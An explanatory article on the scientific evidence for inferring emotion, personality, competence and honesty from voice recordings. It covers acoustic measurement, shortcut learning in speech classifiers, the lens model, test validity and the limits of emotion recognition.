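# Inferring personality, competence, emotion and honesty from the voice: the scientific evidence

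## What a voice carries and how software measures it

People judge speakers by their voices as well as their words. They may take a quick, loud talker for an extravert, or a hesitant one for a weak job candidate or a liar. Software now makes the same kinds of inference. Employers use systems that score recorded interviews, police forces have bought devices that supposedly detect lying, and clinical researchers look for signs of depression or Parkinson's disease in short recordings. These inferences rest on paralinguistic cues, which are features of how a person says something, such as pitch, loudness, pace, pauses and voice quality. How much these cues reveal differs a good deal between emotion, personality, competence and honesty, partly because of how the body produces speech and how computers measure it.

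### How the body makes a voice

Švec and Zhang (2025) describe the lungs as the voice's power supply in *Application of nonlinear dynamics theory to understanding normal and pathologic voices*. The lungs push air up through the larynx, where two elastic folds of tissue, the vocal folds, swing together and apart and break the stream into pulses, producing a buzz. The buzz travels through the throat, mouth and nose (the vocal tract), whose shape strengthens some frequencies and weakens others. Phoneticians call this account source-filter theory, with the vocal folds as the source and the vocal tract as the filter.

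Pitch is the rate at which the vocal folds vibrate, measured in hertz (cycles per second). Its technical name is fundamental frequency, or F0. Long, heavy folds vibrate slowly, and stiff ones vibrate quickly. Pitch also rises when a speaker pushes harder from the lungs, because this raises the air pressure under the folds. *Respiratory kinematics and the regulation of subglottic pressure for phonation* describes this relationship between pressure and pitch in singing.

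Formants are the resonant frequencies of the vocal tract, which acts as the filter. A speaker shifts them by moving the tongue, jaw and lips. The vowels "ee" and "ah" differ mainly in their formants, as *Rethinking the frequency code* explains. A longer tract also has lower formants, so a formant measurement depends on both the vowel and the speaker's anatomy.

For the remaining cues researchers have a common reference. Eyben, Scherer and colleagues (2016), in *The Geneva Minimalistic Acoustic Parameter Set (GeMAPS)*, published definitions that grew out of a 2013 meeting of voice and speech scientists. Loudness in their set is an estimate of how strong a sound seems to the human ear, which responds to some frequencies more than others. Voice quality, the property that makes a voice rough, breathy or clear, needs several measures. One of them, jitter, is the unevenness in the timing of the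 folds. If T₁, T₂ and so on are the lengths of successive vibrations, then

jitter = average of |Tₙ − Tₙ₋₁| ÷ average of Tₙ

Jitter is the average difference in length between consecutive vibrations, divided by their mean length. Vibrations lasting 8.0, 8.1 and 7.9 milliseconds differ by 0.1 and 0.2, an average of 0.15. Dividing that by the mean length of 8.0 gives a jitter of about 1.9 per cent. Shimmer is the same calculation using the height of each vibration instead of its length. The harmonics-to-noise ratio compares the energy in the regular part of the sound with the energy in the hiss, and tends to be low in hoarse voices.

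The set measures speech rate and pauses crudely. It estimates syllables per second by counting the stretches in which the vocal folds vibrate, and estimates pauses from the average length of the stretches in which they don't. The vocal folds don't vibrate during an "s" either, so the software counts some consonants as pauses.

### Body, state and habit

Voices differ between people, and one person's voice changes from hour to hour, because of the speaker's body, temporary state and habits. Any one of these is hard to infer from a recording because all three affect the same few measurements.

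Of all bodily traits, sex makes the largest difference to the voice. He, Tang and Xian (2026), in *Acoustic and perceptual evidence relevant to sexual selection in human voice dimorphism*, recorded 40 women and 40 men reading the same Mandarin passage. The women's pitch was 97.5 Hz higher on average, a gap of about four standard deviations. Within each sex, height was barely correlated with pitch (−0.10 for men and −0.21 for women, neither clearly different from zero), though a sample of forty per sex could miss a weak link. According to *Volitional exaggeration of body size through fundamental and formant frequency modulation*, the larynx grows largely independently of the rest of the body, whereas bone confines the vocal tract, so formants follow size more closely than pitch does. Even so, formants account for only about a tenth of the variation in size, according to a meta-analysis cited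 in *Hearing the physical condition*. In an experiment reviewed in *Visual biases in evaluation of speakers' and singers' voice type*, listeners estimated height and weight from pitch and formant spacing with some consistency, but they were usually wrong.

Ageing and disease also alter the way the vocal folds vibrate. Švec and Zhang stress that a slight change in the folds' shape, stiffness or symmetry, or in lung pressure, can cause an abrupt jump in pitch or sudden roughness. *Visual biases* also describes a study in which women's pitch rose by about one semitone after weight-loss surgery (a semitone is the step between neighbouring piano keys, roughly a 6 per cent change in frequency). Mental illness may also affect the voice. In *Using voice analysis as an early indicator of risk for depression* (2024), young adults whose questionnaire answers put them at higher risk spoke about 1.5 semitones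 lower on average than those at low risk. After allowing for gender, anxiety, wellbeing and country of origin, risk group explained about 2 per cent of the variation in pitch, so pitch is a very weak guide to any one person's risk even though the groups differed.

Temporary states affect the voice mostly through the muscles. In the theory behind the Geneva set, as Eyben and colleagues describe it, emotion changes bodily arousal and muscle tension, and the tension then changes how the vocal folds vibrate and how the mouth articulates. The studies they survey link stress to greater intensity and higher average pitch, and boredom to the range and variability of pitch. A cold can swell the vocal folds, making them heavier so that they vibrate more slowly. A tired speaker may slow down and pause for longer.

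Habit also shapes the voice, through accent, the register a person adopts for a given audience, and the role a person plays at work. Speakers with some English accents end plain statements on a rising pitch, and a receptionist may have a telephone voice that friends would not recognise. People also have some voluntary control over even the cues that anatomy sets most firmly. In *Efficacy in deceptive vocal exaggeration of human body size*, men and women lowered both their pitch and the spacing of their formants when asked to sound larger than they were, and raised both when asked to sound smaller.

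A young man in a job interview might say, "I left that company in March," at an average pitch of 135 Hz. In a sample of young men in *Vocal Cues to Male Physical Formidability*, the mean was 120.5 Hz, with a standard deviation of 14.9 and a range from 94 to 167, so he is about one standard deviation above average. This may simply be his voice, or he may normally speak at 120 Hz and have gone up two semitones. He may be nervous, either about March or about interviews in general. A poor connection may be making him talk loudly, with the extra air pressure raising his pitch. He may be trying to sound agreeable, or his accent may put a rise at the end of the sentence. The software may also have made a mistake. Pitch trackers sometimes jump by an octave, and a study by He and colleagues had to drop two of its 82 recruits because the standard method could not extract a reliable pitch from them.

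A recording of the same man chatting with a friend would show his ordinary pitch, which would settle the first point but not the others. Any value of pitch, or of any other single cue, can have more than one explanation, and different causes can cancel each other out. If stress raises pitch and depression lowers it, a man with both may have an average pitch.

### From recording to score

The same ambiguity affects software, which has more measurements but less information about the situation. A microphone first turns air pressure into a stream of numbers, often 16,000 a second for speech. The distance from mouth to microphone, the recording level, the room's echo and the compression on a telephone line all affect these numbers before any analysis starts.

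The program then cuts the stream into short overlapping frames. Eyben and colleagues use 60-millisecond frames for pitch, jitter and shimmer and 20-millisecond frames for loudness and formants, and start a new frame every 10 milliseconds. Frames have to be short because speech changes quickly, but the program needs several vibrations of the vocal folds to estimate their rate. At 120 Hz, a 60-millisecond frame holds about seven.

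In older systems, people decide in advance what to measure. The best-known program, openSMILE, computes pitch, loudness, formants and other features for every frame, then summarises each one over the whole utterance by its average, its spread and a few other statistics. With the extended Geneva set, a ten-second answer yields around a thousand frames with 25 measurements each, which the program reduces to 88 numbers. Another set has 6,373. When Eyben and colleagues classified speech from five collections as high or low in arousal (how worked up the speaker is), they scored 79.7 per cent with the 88 features and 78.0 with the 6,373, where guessing would score 50. For telling positive from negative feeling, the larger set was slightly ahead, at 67.2 against 66.4. Very large sets also make it easier for a model to fit chance patterns in a small collection.

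Different programs can give different values for the same voice feature. *Surfboard* (2020) compared openSMILE with Praat, the program most phoneticians use, and found that they ranked the same recordings quite differently. The rank correlation was 0.30 for jitter and 0.43 for shimmer, where 1 would mean identical order. *Can We Trust Machine Learning* (2025) found significant differences between the two programs on every feature it compared. In one comparison, openSMILE measured an average speech rate of 5.78 syllables a second, while Praat measured 54.12, which is impossible for a human. Errors in dividing the audio between speakers probably disrupted Praat's method of finding syllables. Findings about jitter or speech rate therefore depend partly on the program and its settings.

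Newer systems do not use a list of acoustic features. A neural network such as wav2vec 2.0 first trains on unlabeled speech, 960 hours of it in the basic version, by learning to pick out the right content for hidden parts of the signal. It can then convert any recording into a series of vectors called speech embeddings, with 768 numbers for each short slice of time. Together these numbers capture a great deal about the sound, but no single number represents pitch or loudness. In *Who is Speaking or Who is Depressed*, Yeh, Sun and colleagues (2026) used embeddings in the usual way to classify interview speech as depressed or not. They averaged the vectors over time and fed the result to a single-layer classifier.

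Either route ends with a model that somebody fits to labels. The training data pair each recording with an answer, such as "angry", "depressed" or a personality rating, and the fitting procedure looks for weights that reproduce the answers. In the simplest case the model multiplies every feature x by a weight w, adds the products and a constant b, and squeezes the total into a number between 0 and 1:

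z = b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + …, and score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−z)

A total of z = 1 gives a score of 0.73. This score expresses how closely the recording resembles the training recordings labelled "angry", not a 73 per cent chance that the speaker is angry. Whether those labels were accurate is a separate question of validity.

### Words, sound, or both

A system can also ignore the voice and work from a transcript. In *Automated Video Interview Personality Assessments*, Hickman, Bosch and colleagues (2021) used both words and voice to score personality from mock job interviews. IBM's speech recogniser transcribed the audio, and other programs counted the words, sorted them into 70 dictionary categories and tallied single words and two-word phrases. The program openSMILE extracted vocal features from the same audio, including pitch, jitter, shimmer, loudness and pauses. Another program measured facial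 movement, and the model combined all three sets of measurements.

A transcript contains the same "fine" whether the speaker was cheerful or furious. It leaves out room echo and microphone hiss, although these can still cause the speech recogniser to mishear words. Recognisers also mishear some accents more often than others. Many voice assistants used a recogniser to pass text to a language model, so the model received no information about tone of voice.

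Audio language models take in the sound itself. *A Survey of Large Audio Language Models* (Luo, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes three components. An acoustic encoder turns the recording into vectors, much as wav2vec does. A projector converts those vectors into the form the language model uses for text. The language model then answers from the audio and the user's written question together. If designers represent the sound as a limited set of discrete tokens, compression may discard the nuances of delivery that matter here, while continuous vectors preserve more of them.

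Audio language models let people make inferences about speakers without building a detector. An interview scorer like Hickman's scores only the five traits its designers fitted it to. A user can ask an audio language model whether a speaker sounds honest and get a fluent answer, even if nobody has tested the model on honesty. The answer may be based on the words, the voice or both, and its text doesn't reliably show which.

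### How a model learns the wrong thing

A model learns whatever predicts the labels in its training data. The best-documented problem this causes is speaker leakage, where the same people's voices appear in both the training and test data. For example, a researcher might have ten clips from each of four people. Ana and Ben have depression, and Carla and Dev do not. The researcher shuffles the forty clips, trains a model on thirty and tests it on the other ten, all from voices that were in the training set. A model that has only learned to recognize the four speakers will label every test clip correctly without having learned anything about depression. For a clip from a fifth person, it can only return the label of whichever speaker that person resembles.

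Yeh and colleagues ran this experiment on clinical interviews with 189 people, 56 of them depressed. They kept the test set fixed at 714 clips from 38 speakers and trained the same model twice on 5,117 clips, once with no clips from the test speakers and once with 714. Accuracy was 97.65 per cent with the overlap and 58.74 per cent without it. Always answering "not depressed" would be right for about 70 per cent of the interviewees, though the proportion may differ among the test clips. The best of the twelve versions they tried scored about the same on new speakers, at 70.31 per cent.

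They also tried to remove speaker identity by penalising the network during training for keeping information about who was speaking. On the overlapping data, the network then identified the speaker 67 per cent of the time, down from 91 per cent, where chance is 2.6 per cent. Accuracy on new speakers rose only to 62.36 per cent.

The same problem is more widespread in emotion recognition. For one standard collection, in which ten speakers hold conversations in pairs, *EMO-SUPERB* (2024) reports that half of previous studies split the recordings at random. Clips often contain the partner's voice too, so a clean test has to keep both members of a pair in the same set, either training or test. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Baah-Mensah and Owusu (2026) rebuilt seven models from five published papers and tested each with and without the overlap. Removing it lowered accuracy in every case, by between 6.9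 and 63.1 percentage points. The largest fall, from 88.1 to 25.0 per cent, was on a collection with four speakers, where guessing gives 14.3 per cent. Baah-Mensah and Owusu traced the leaks to random splitting, to adjusting the features with statistics that included the test speakers, and to making altered copies of clips (slower, noisier or higher-pitched) before splitting them, which puts near-duplicates in both sets.

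Their explanation, that the models had been recognising speakers, needs some qualification. In acted collections, unlike depression ones, recognising the speaker does not reveal the label, because every actor records every emotion. More likely the models had learned how a particular actor performs anger, and had benefited from the near-duplicates. Part of the fall must also come from a lack of training data, because holding out one of four speakers leaves at most three to learn from. The distinction hardly matters to someone deciding whether to buy such a system, since it will not have been trained on its users' voices. The model built on wav2vec held up best, dropping from 96.8 to 89.9 per cent on a German collection of acted emotion, though it too lost 25.7 points on the four-speaker collection.

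Test scores can be inflated when the same sentences, as well as the same speakers, appear in both the training and test data. Atmaja and Sasou (2022), in *Effect of different splitting criteria on the performance of speech emotion recognition*, found that models did worse on new sentences than on new speakers. A system that supposedly measures tone may therefore have learned the sounds of particular sentences. Oddly, withholding sentences alone hurt performance more than withholding both sentences and speakers, so some of the difference may be due to chance in how the data were split.

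In the last kind of shortcut, a classifier relies on something other than speech. This is called the Clever Hans effect, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was in fact watching its questioner. *Clever Hans Effect Found in Automatic Detection of Alzheimer's Disease through Speech* (2024) examined a widely used collection of recordings of people with and without the disease. The researchers used the time stamps in the transcripts to separate the participant's speech, the interviewer's speech and the silences. Classifiers given only the silences identified the patients with nearly 100 per cent accuracy, apparently because the background of the recordings differed between the groups.

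Jouaiti and Ma (2026), in *All I Hear is Noise*, repeated the test on five other clinical collections. They scored models with a weighted F1, which balances misses against false alarms and runs from 0 to 1. For dysarthria, a disorder of the muscles of speech, models using wav2vec embeddings scored 0.90 on the silences and 0.87 on the full recordings. In a collection of people who stutter, models identified the recording location from the silences alone with a score of 0.89. On one Parkinson's collection, the score fell from 0.74 on full audio to 0.46 on silence, as expected if the speech matters. The dysarthria collection has only 15 speakers, which leaves about three for testing. The gaps between words can also contain breaths, so the silences may carry information about the speaker as well as the room.

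The researchers found that loudness had the most influence on the dysarthria model. Loudness depends on the speaker's muscles, but also on the recording level and the distance to the microphone. After they equalised the volume of all the recordings to remove these differences, the silent parts still gave a score of 0.92.

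## How to tell whether a voice score is valid

Even if a developer has removed every shortcut and a model responds only to the voice, its scores may mislead because the labels in its training data may not describe the speakers. Personality labels usually come either from questionnaires that speakers answer about themselves or from listeners who rate them from a recording. *Analysis and Modeling of Self-Reported and Observer-Reported Personality Scores* (2024) notes that most speech-based systems predict one or the other, and that it is unclear which is preferable. Emotion labels have the same problem, since they may record either the emotion an actor intended or the one listeners heard.

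A model fitted to listeners' ratings predicts what people will think of a speaker. This is a reasonable aim for a speech coach whose client worries about sounding nervous, or for a company choosing a synthetic voice. An employer or a police officer wants to know what the speaker is actually like, which is usually much harder to predict. When Hickman and colleagues trained models on interviewers' ratings, the scores correlated with those ratings at about 0.40, but models trained on interviewees' self-reports managed only 0.12 with the self-reports. (A correlation, written r, is 0 when two measures have no straight-line relationship and 1 when they rise together perfectly.)

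### The lens model

Psychologists use the lens model to keep impressions apart from facts. *Brunswik's Lens Model* (Kaufmann, Adelman and colleagues, 2025) traces it to Fritz Heider, whose idea Egon Brunswik turned into a framework for studying visual perception. Nobody perceives an object's distance directly, so the mind estimates it by combining cues, such as the size and clarity of an image, much as a lens gathers scattered rays. In 1955 Kenneth Hammond applied the model to judgments of people. Ten clinical psychologists estimated the IQs of 78 patients from their responses to inkblots, and the typical psychologist's estimates correlated at 0.47 with the patients' test scores.

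For a voice, the lens model puts the speaker's actual trait or state on one side and the listener's judgment on the other, with paralinguistic cues between them. Cue validity is how strongly a cue is associated with the trait, and cue utilisation is how strongly listeners rely on it. Judgments are accurate when the two match across the cues. If extraverts do talk more loudly and listeners treat loudness as a sign of extraversion, the listeners will tend to be right. If they rely on a cue unrelated to the trait, they will do no better than chance, even if they feel sure of their judgment.

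### Agreement without accuracy

Scherer (1978), in *Personality inference from voice quality*, measured every link in this chain for 24 American men who had taken part in simulated jury discussions. Three acquaintances of each man rated his personality, and these ratings served as the criterion. Scherer cut 20 seconds of each man's speech into pieces and rejoined them in random order, which removed the words and most of the rhythm, pauses and intonation but preserved the voice quality. Six phoneticians rated the voices on features such as pitch, loudness and nasality. Ten students described them in everyday terms such as "sharp", "warm" or "gloomy", and nine others guessed the men's personalities.

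Extraversion was the only one of the five traits that the students judged with any accuracy (r = 0.41). Men whose acquaintances considered them extraverted tended to speak more loudly and more nasally (r = 0.43 for each). Louder voices sounded sharper and less gloomy to the students, who judged men with such voices to be more extraverted.

Men with a reputation for emotional stability also tended to speak loudly (0.41), so the voice did carry some information about the trait. But the students associated stability with warm, resonant, low-pitched voices. They heard loud voices as high and sharp, so they rated loud speakers as less stable.

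The students nevertheless agreed with one another. Their averaged stability ratings had a reliability of 0.76, which is the correlation expected with the average ratings of another nine similar students. The reliability was 0.71 for extraversion, which they judged more accurately. Four of the everyday voice descriptions accounted for 66 per cent of the variation in the stability ratings, so scores from a model using those four would correlate at about 0.81 with the students' impressions of these men but reveal little about how stable the men were.

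Scherer suggests that the students borrowed a rule that works for passing states. Pitch tends to rise under stress, so a high voice may well be a sign that somebody is tense now, and listeners extend this to the speaker's lasting character. Any rule that listeners share, right or wrong, produces agreement, and averaging makes the agreement look stronger. If the typical pair of judges correlates at r̄, the reliability of the average of k judges is

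reliability = k × r̄ ÷ (1 + (k − 1) × r̄)

A reliability of 0.76 from nine judges implies that two judges' ratings correlated at only about 0.26 on average. With fifty judges, reliability would be about 0.95, because averaging cancels out individual differences between judges. Averaging does not remove a mistake the judges share.

The study is more useful as a demonstration of the method than as a measurement of how well people judge extraversion. With only 24 speakers, a correlation of 0.41 means the true value could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.01 to 0.70, although Scherer had found a correlation of 0.61 in an earlier study with 12 speakers. He compared eight voice ratings with five traits, and four of the forty correlations passed the usual 5 per cent test, when about two would be expected to pass by chance. He also chose acquaintances' ratings over self-ratings partly because listeners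 had predicted them better in the earlier study, which made a positive result more likely.

### The lens model equation

Psychologists in the 1960s turned the lens into a formula that shows where accuracy is lost. It needs two regressions, one predicting the criterion from the cues and the other predicting the judgments from the same cues. As Karelaia and Hogarth (2007), in *Determinants of linear judgment*, set it out,

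rₐ = G × Rₑ × Rₛ + C × √(1 − Rₑ²) × √(1 − Rₛ²)

- rₐ is accuracy, the correlation between judgment and criterion.
- Rₑ is the correlation between the criterion and the best weighted combination of the cues, or how much the voice gives away.
- Rₛ is the correlation between the judgments and the weighted combination of cues that best reproduces them, or how consistently the judge applies a rule.
- G is the correlation between the predictions of the two regressions, or how closely the judge's weights match the right ones.
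- C is the correlation between what the two regressions leave unexplained. It differs from zero if, for example, the judge picks up a cue that the researchers did not measure.

When C is zero, accuracy is G × Rₑ × Rₛ. None of these can exceed 1, so accuracy cannot exceed Rₑ. Scherer's measured cues explained 35 per cent of the variation in extraversion and 22 per cent in emotional stability, and the square roots give Rₑ values of 0.59 and 0.47. No listener who combined those cues by simple weighting could have been more accurate than that. Both figures are probably too high, because Scherer picked the cues that correlated best in the same 24 men. Other cues, including the pauses and intonation he had masked, might raise the limit.

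Karelaia and Hogarth averaged the terms over 259 judgment tasks, most of them unrelated to voices. Mean accuracy was 0.55, and the mean terms were 0.81 for G, 0.79 for Rₑ, 0.80 for Rₛ and 0.05 for C. Matching (G) was worse when there were more than three cues (0.71 against 0.88), as there usually are with a voice.

Software can also outperform the people who trained it, because a model of a judge applies that judge's weights with perfect consistency. In the equation, Rₛ becomes 1 and accuracy becomes G × Rₑ. In Karelaia and Hogarth's data, the models' accuracy averaged 0.64, compared with 0.55 for the judges. The gain depends on the judge's weights being roughly right. If G is 0.1 and Rₑ is 0.5, a perfectly consistent model has an accuracy of 0.05.

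### Reliability and the kinds of validity

*Validity*, a chapter of the *Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing*, defines validity as the degree to which evidence and theory support a particular interpretation of test scores for a proposed use. A test is therefore valid only for a given interpretation and use. For example, a loudness score might predict well whether strangers will find someone outgoing but be useless for predicting whether that person will sell insurance.

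Reliability is the consistency of a score. Test-retest reliability is the correlation between people's scores on two occasions, and it matters most for traits, which by definition last. Hickman and colleagues cite values between 0.63 and 0.83 for personality questionnaires taken six years apart, and between 0.26 and 0.35 for job interviews a year apart. A score for fear should change when the fear passes. Reliability is necessary for validity but proves little by itself. For example, a program that measured callers' average pitch and labelled it "honesty" would give fairly repeatable scores even if pitch had nothing to do with honesty.

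A score has convergent validity if it agrees with other measures of the same thing. A voice-based extraversion score, for example, should correlate with scores on an extraversion questionnaire or with ratings by people who know the speaker. A score has discriminant validity if it does not correlate strongly with measures of different things. If a system's scores for conscientiousness and extraversion rise and fall together, both may reflect a general good impression of the speaker instead of two separate traits.

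Criterion validity is the correlation between a score and an outcome that matters, such as job performance. It is concurrent if researchers measure both at the same time and predictive if they measure the outcome later. A textbook chapter also called *Validity* warns of criterion contamination, an artificial overlap between the measure and the outcome. This would happen if managers saw applicants' voice scores before rating their work.

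Random error in either measure lowers the correlation between them. The formula, which Charles Spearman devised and *A standard for test reliability in group research* explains, is

observed r = true r × √(reliability of the score × reliability of the criterion)

Measurement error can make the relationship between a vocal trait score and job performance look weaker than it is. If the correlation without measurement error is 0.50, and the score and the managers' ratings each have a reliability of 0.60, the observed correlation is 0.50 × √(0.60 × 0.60) = 0.30.

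Researchers sometimes estimate the true correlation by dividing the observed one by the square root of the product of the two measures' reliabilities. The estimate can be far off. In a simulation in *Why many studies of individual differences with inhibition tasks may not localize correlations*, where the true correlation was 0.80, the corrected values ranged from 0.38 to 1.72, although no correlation can exceed 1. A corrected correlation also overstates how well the software will work for an employer, because it assumes a perfect score and the employer has to make decisions with a noisy one.

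### What a correlation means for one person

The square of a correlation is the share of variation that two measures have in common, so r = 0.30 means 9 per cent. Many people find this hard to picture, and a probability is easier. If both measures follow a normal distribution (the bell curve), the chance that someone who scores above the median on one is also above the median on the other is

0.5 + arcsin(r) ÷ π

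with the angle in radians. Liu, Carlson and Kelley (2019), in *Common language effect size for correlations*, illustrate it with the heights of fathers and sons, which correlate at 0.40. A son whose father is taller than average has a 63 per cent chance of being taller than average himself.

The formula comes from geometry. If both measures are scaled to have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, the second can be written as r times the first plus √(1 − r²) times an independent random part. On a graph of the first measure against the random part, people are equally likely to lie in any direction from the centre. Those above average on both measures fill a wedge with an angle of π/2 + arcsin(r). Dividing this angle by π, the angle of the half-circle containing everyone above average on the first measure, gives the formula.

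| Correlation (r) | Variation explained (r²) | Chance of placing a person on the correct side of the median |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 1% | 53% |
| 0.20 | 4% | 56% |
| 0.30 | 9% | 60% |
| 0.40 | 16% | 63% |
| 0.50 | 25% | 67% |
| 0.70 | 49% | 75% |
| 0.90 | 81% | 86% |

Suppose an employer scores 1,000 applicants with software whose scores have a correlation of 0.30 with job performance, and keeps the top 500. About 300 of them would be above-average workers, compared with 250 if the employer had chosen at random. The extra 50 may be worth having, but the software would also have rejected about 200 above-average applicants.

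Predictions are better at the extremes. Gardner and Neufeld, in *What the Correlation Coefficient Really Tells Us About the Individual*, calculated that at r = 0.50 a person in the top tenth on one measure has a 32 per cent chance of being in the top tenth on the other, compared with 10 per cent if the measures were unrelated. For the middle 80 per cent of people, raising the correlation from 0.10 to 0.50 barely improves the chance of landing in the same tenth on both, and the largest increase is from 11 to 17 per cent. These figures concern qualities that everyone has to some degree. When a test looks for something rare, such as lying among travellers, most of the people it flags can be innocent even if the test is much more accurate.

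### Why a good test result may not carry over

Developers usually report a model's accuracy on held-out data, which are recordings they set aside before training. This guards against over-fitting, in which a model learns quirks of its training examples. But held-out recordings from the same collection usually share its microphones, instructions to speakers and raters. If the raters all misjudge high voices in the same way, a model that learns their error will do well on the held-out recordings, because those labels contain the same error.

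A cross-corpus test, which trains a model on one collection and tests it on another, removes some of this overlap. If both collections use listeners' ratings, the test still measures agreement with listeners, so evidence about the speaker also requires an independent criterion. Using a score for a new purpose requires evidence too. The California State Personnel Board's selection manual reproduces a rule from an older edition of the *Standards* that anyone who uses a test in a way that has not been validated must justify that use, with new evidence if necessary. According to Hickman and colleagues, some vendors of automated video interviews train their models on answers to one set of questions and then let client companies write their own. Different questions can draw out different behaviour and so change which cues are associated with a trait.

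Cue validity may also differ between groups of speakers. In Scherer's earlier study, both American and German listeners could judge extraversion in American speakers and dominance in German speakers. The samples were small, so the contrast may be partly due to chance. If it is real, a model trained to detect extraversion in American voices could pass every test on new American speakers and still judge German speakers poorly.

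## Recognising emotion from speech

People infer emotion from voices more readily than personality or honesty. Researchers have compared how speakers sound with the emotions they meant to express and those they felt. Listeners do fairly well when actors perform strong emotions but much worse with everyday speech, as does software.

### What listeners can hear

In the usual experiment, an actor reads a neutrally worded sentence several times, each in a different emotional tone. Listeners choose an emotion for each recording from a list, and researchers compare their scores with chance. *Good vibrations*, a review of research on positive emotions in the voice, found 20 studies that reported such scores, and listeners beat chance in all of them. On average they recognised 60 per cent of the emotions from tone of speech and 72 per cent from wordless sounds such as laughs. Amusement and relief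 were among the easiest to identify, and pride among the hardest. Actors supplied the voices in 81 per cent of the research reviewed.

These percentages mean little unless we know how many options listeners had, since 60 per cent is impressive with ten options and poor with two. A clearer case is Emozionalmente, a collection of recordings in which 431 Italian speakers acted seven emotions, including neutrality. *Label Authority in Speech Emotion Recognition* (Giordano, Giacomelli and colleagues, 2026) analysed 34,510 judgments of these recordings by 829 listeners. The listeners chose the intended emotion 66.4 per cent of the time, compared with 14.3 per cent expected from guessing. They most often confused fear with sadness, joy with surprise, and disgust with sadness.

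Milder emotions are harder to recognise. In *Voice-Native LLMs Hear Frustration but Do Not Listen to It* (2026), ten people judged whether 100 short clips sounded frustrated or neutral, and 65.3 per cent of their answers were right, compared with the 50 per cent expected from guessing. They heard frustration in only 56 per cent of the frustrated clips and in 25 per cent of the neutral ones. The majority answer was right for 71 of the 100 clips.

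Actors typically perform anger and joy in a loud, fast, high-pitched voice and sadness in a quiet, slow, low one. Pitch seems to matter most to listeners. *Cortical haemodynamic responses predict individual ability to recognise vocal emotions* reports that when the pitch variation in recordings of angry, happy and sad speech was flattened, listeners tended to call all three unemotional. Making loudness and pace uninformative as well lowered accuracy further, but by less. Some listeners may have chosen "unemotional" because they weren't sure.

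### Arousal and valence

Anger and joy sound alike in several respects because in both the speaker is highly aroused, or worked up. They differ in valence, which is how positive or negative the feeling is. Vocal cues indicate arousal more clearly than valence or any particular emotion, according to the research surveyed in *Music Communicates Affects, Not Basic Emotions*. Findings on valence are inconsistent. *Characteristics of vocal cues, facial action units, and emotions* cites one study that linked higher average pitch to negative emotion and another that linked it to positive emotion. Software used by Eyben and colleagues likewise classified arousal more accurately than valence.

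El-Tawil, Sampath and Mower Provost (2026), in *What You Feel Is Not What They See*, compared models that heard the sound with models that read only the transcript. They trained both kinds on listeners' ratings of podcast speech, then tested them on other recordings. Their measure, the concordance correlation coefficient (CCC), is a stricter version of an ordinary correlation:

CCC = 2 × r × s₁ × s₂ ÷ (s₁² + s₂² + (m₁ − m₂)²)

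Here r is the correlation between the predictions and the ratings, s₁ and s₂ are their standard deviations, and m₁ and m₂ are their averages. A model that always predicts one standard deviation above the rating has a correlation of 1 but a CCC of only 0.67.

On unscripted English monologues, the audio model scored 0.48 for arousal and the two text models both scored 0.11. For valence, the audio model scored 0.42 and the text models 0.62 and 0.64. So a transcript is a poor guide to how excited someone sounds, but a better guide than the audio to whether they are speaking positively.

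Even the audio model's valence score may depend partly on the words spoken. Newer speech networks predict valence much better than older software did, and Triantafyllopoulos, Batliner and Schuller (2025), in *Charting 15 years of progress in deep learning for speech emotion recognition*, attribute this improvement to the networks' implicit use of what people say. An audio network can learn to associate the sound of "wonderful" with positive emotion without a transcript.

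When people hear natural speech, including the words, they agree on valence at least as well as on arousal. *The MSP-Podcast Corpus* (Busso, Lotfian and colleagues, 2025) describes a collection of speech built over ten years from online podcasts. Agreement between raters, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.51 for valence and 0.44 for arousal, where 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce and 1 means perfect agreement. Valence is therefore not especially hard to judge from speech unless the judgement is based on the sound alone.

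### Whether each emotion has its own sound

Basic-emotion theory, which the psychologist Paul Ekman made famous through work on faces, holds that humans evolved a small set of emotions, including anger, fear and joy, each with a characteristic expression. The recognition experiments are its best evidence from the voice. Listeners also do better than chance with speakers from other cultures, though they do better still with speakers from their own. Arousal alone cannot account for these results. A listener who could perfectly tell high arousal from low, but nothing more, would have to guess among the emotions in each group and would score about 29 per cent on the Emozionalmente recordings. Actual listeners scored 66 per cent.

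Lisa Feldman Barrett, another psychologist, is the best-known critic. In her view, a word such as "anger" covers many different states, which people express differently depending on the situation. Someone may go quiet and polite when angry with a manager but shout when angry with a referee. Listeners work out the emotion largely from context, which a laboratory recording lacks. *Music Communicates Affects, Not Basic Emotions* applies similar reasoning to the voice. After decades of measurement, researchers still struggle to find acoustic patterns that separate one emotion from another, and clear patterns may appear only when speakers act out intense emotions.

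The experiments also give listeners a list of emotions to choose from, which can make their answers more uniform than their impressions. Busso and colleagues let raters type in their own labels. The most common additions were "confused", "excited" and "concerned", none of which was on the main list.

A high score on acted speech shows that speakers and listeners share an idea of how anger sounds or, in the terms of the lens model, that listeners use the same cues as actors. It cannot show how often angry people sound that way, because the speakers need not be angry. Defenders of basic emotions can reply that everyday feelings are mostly weak, and that strong ones may still have distinct sounds. Some researchers on vocal expression have proposed roughly this, suggesting that weak states differ only in arousal and valence while intense ones differ in more specific ways. The evidence is consistent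 with this view. If it is right, software could detect little beyond arousal and valence in an ordinary phone call, where most emotion is mild.

### Three labels for one recording

An emotion label on a speech recording can describe what the speaker tried to express, what listeners heard, or what the speaker felt, and these can differ. If a bored speaker is told to sound afraid and most listeners think the result sounds sad, "fear", "sadness" and "boredom" are all correct labels for the recording. Most acted collections record the intended emotion, most collections of natural speech record the emotion listeners heard, and very few record what the speaker felt.

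Giordano and colleagues used Emozionalmente to compare the first two on the same recordings. It has 6,902 clips, 986 for each emotion, and five listeners judged every clip. The most popular answer for each clip matched the instruction 79.1 per cent of the time, compared with 66.4 per cent for single judgments. The higher figure comes from pooling answers, so it does not show how well any one listener can do. The match also depended heavily on how much the five listeners agreed.

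| Votes for the most popular emotion | Clips | Share in which that emotion was the intended one |
|---|---|---|
| 5 of 5 | 1,792 | 100% |
| 4 of 5 | 1,909 | 87% |
| 3 of 5 | 2,070 | 66% |
| Two emotions tied | 715 | 60% |
| 2 of 5, no tie | 416 | 48% |

All five listeners agreed on only about a quarter of the clips, but they were never unanimously wrong. Poor sound explains little of the disagreement. Excluding judgments in which listeners complained about the audio raised agreement (alpha) only from 0.476 to 0.501.

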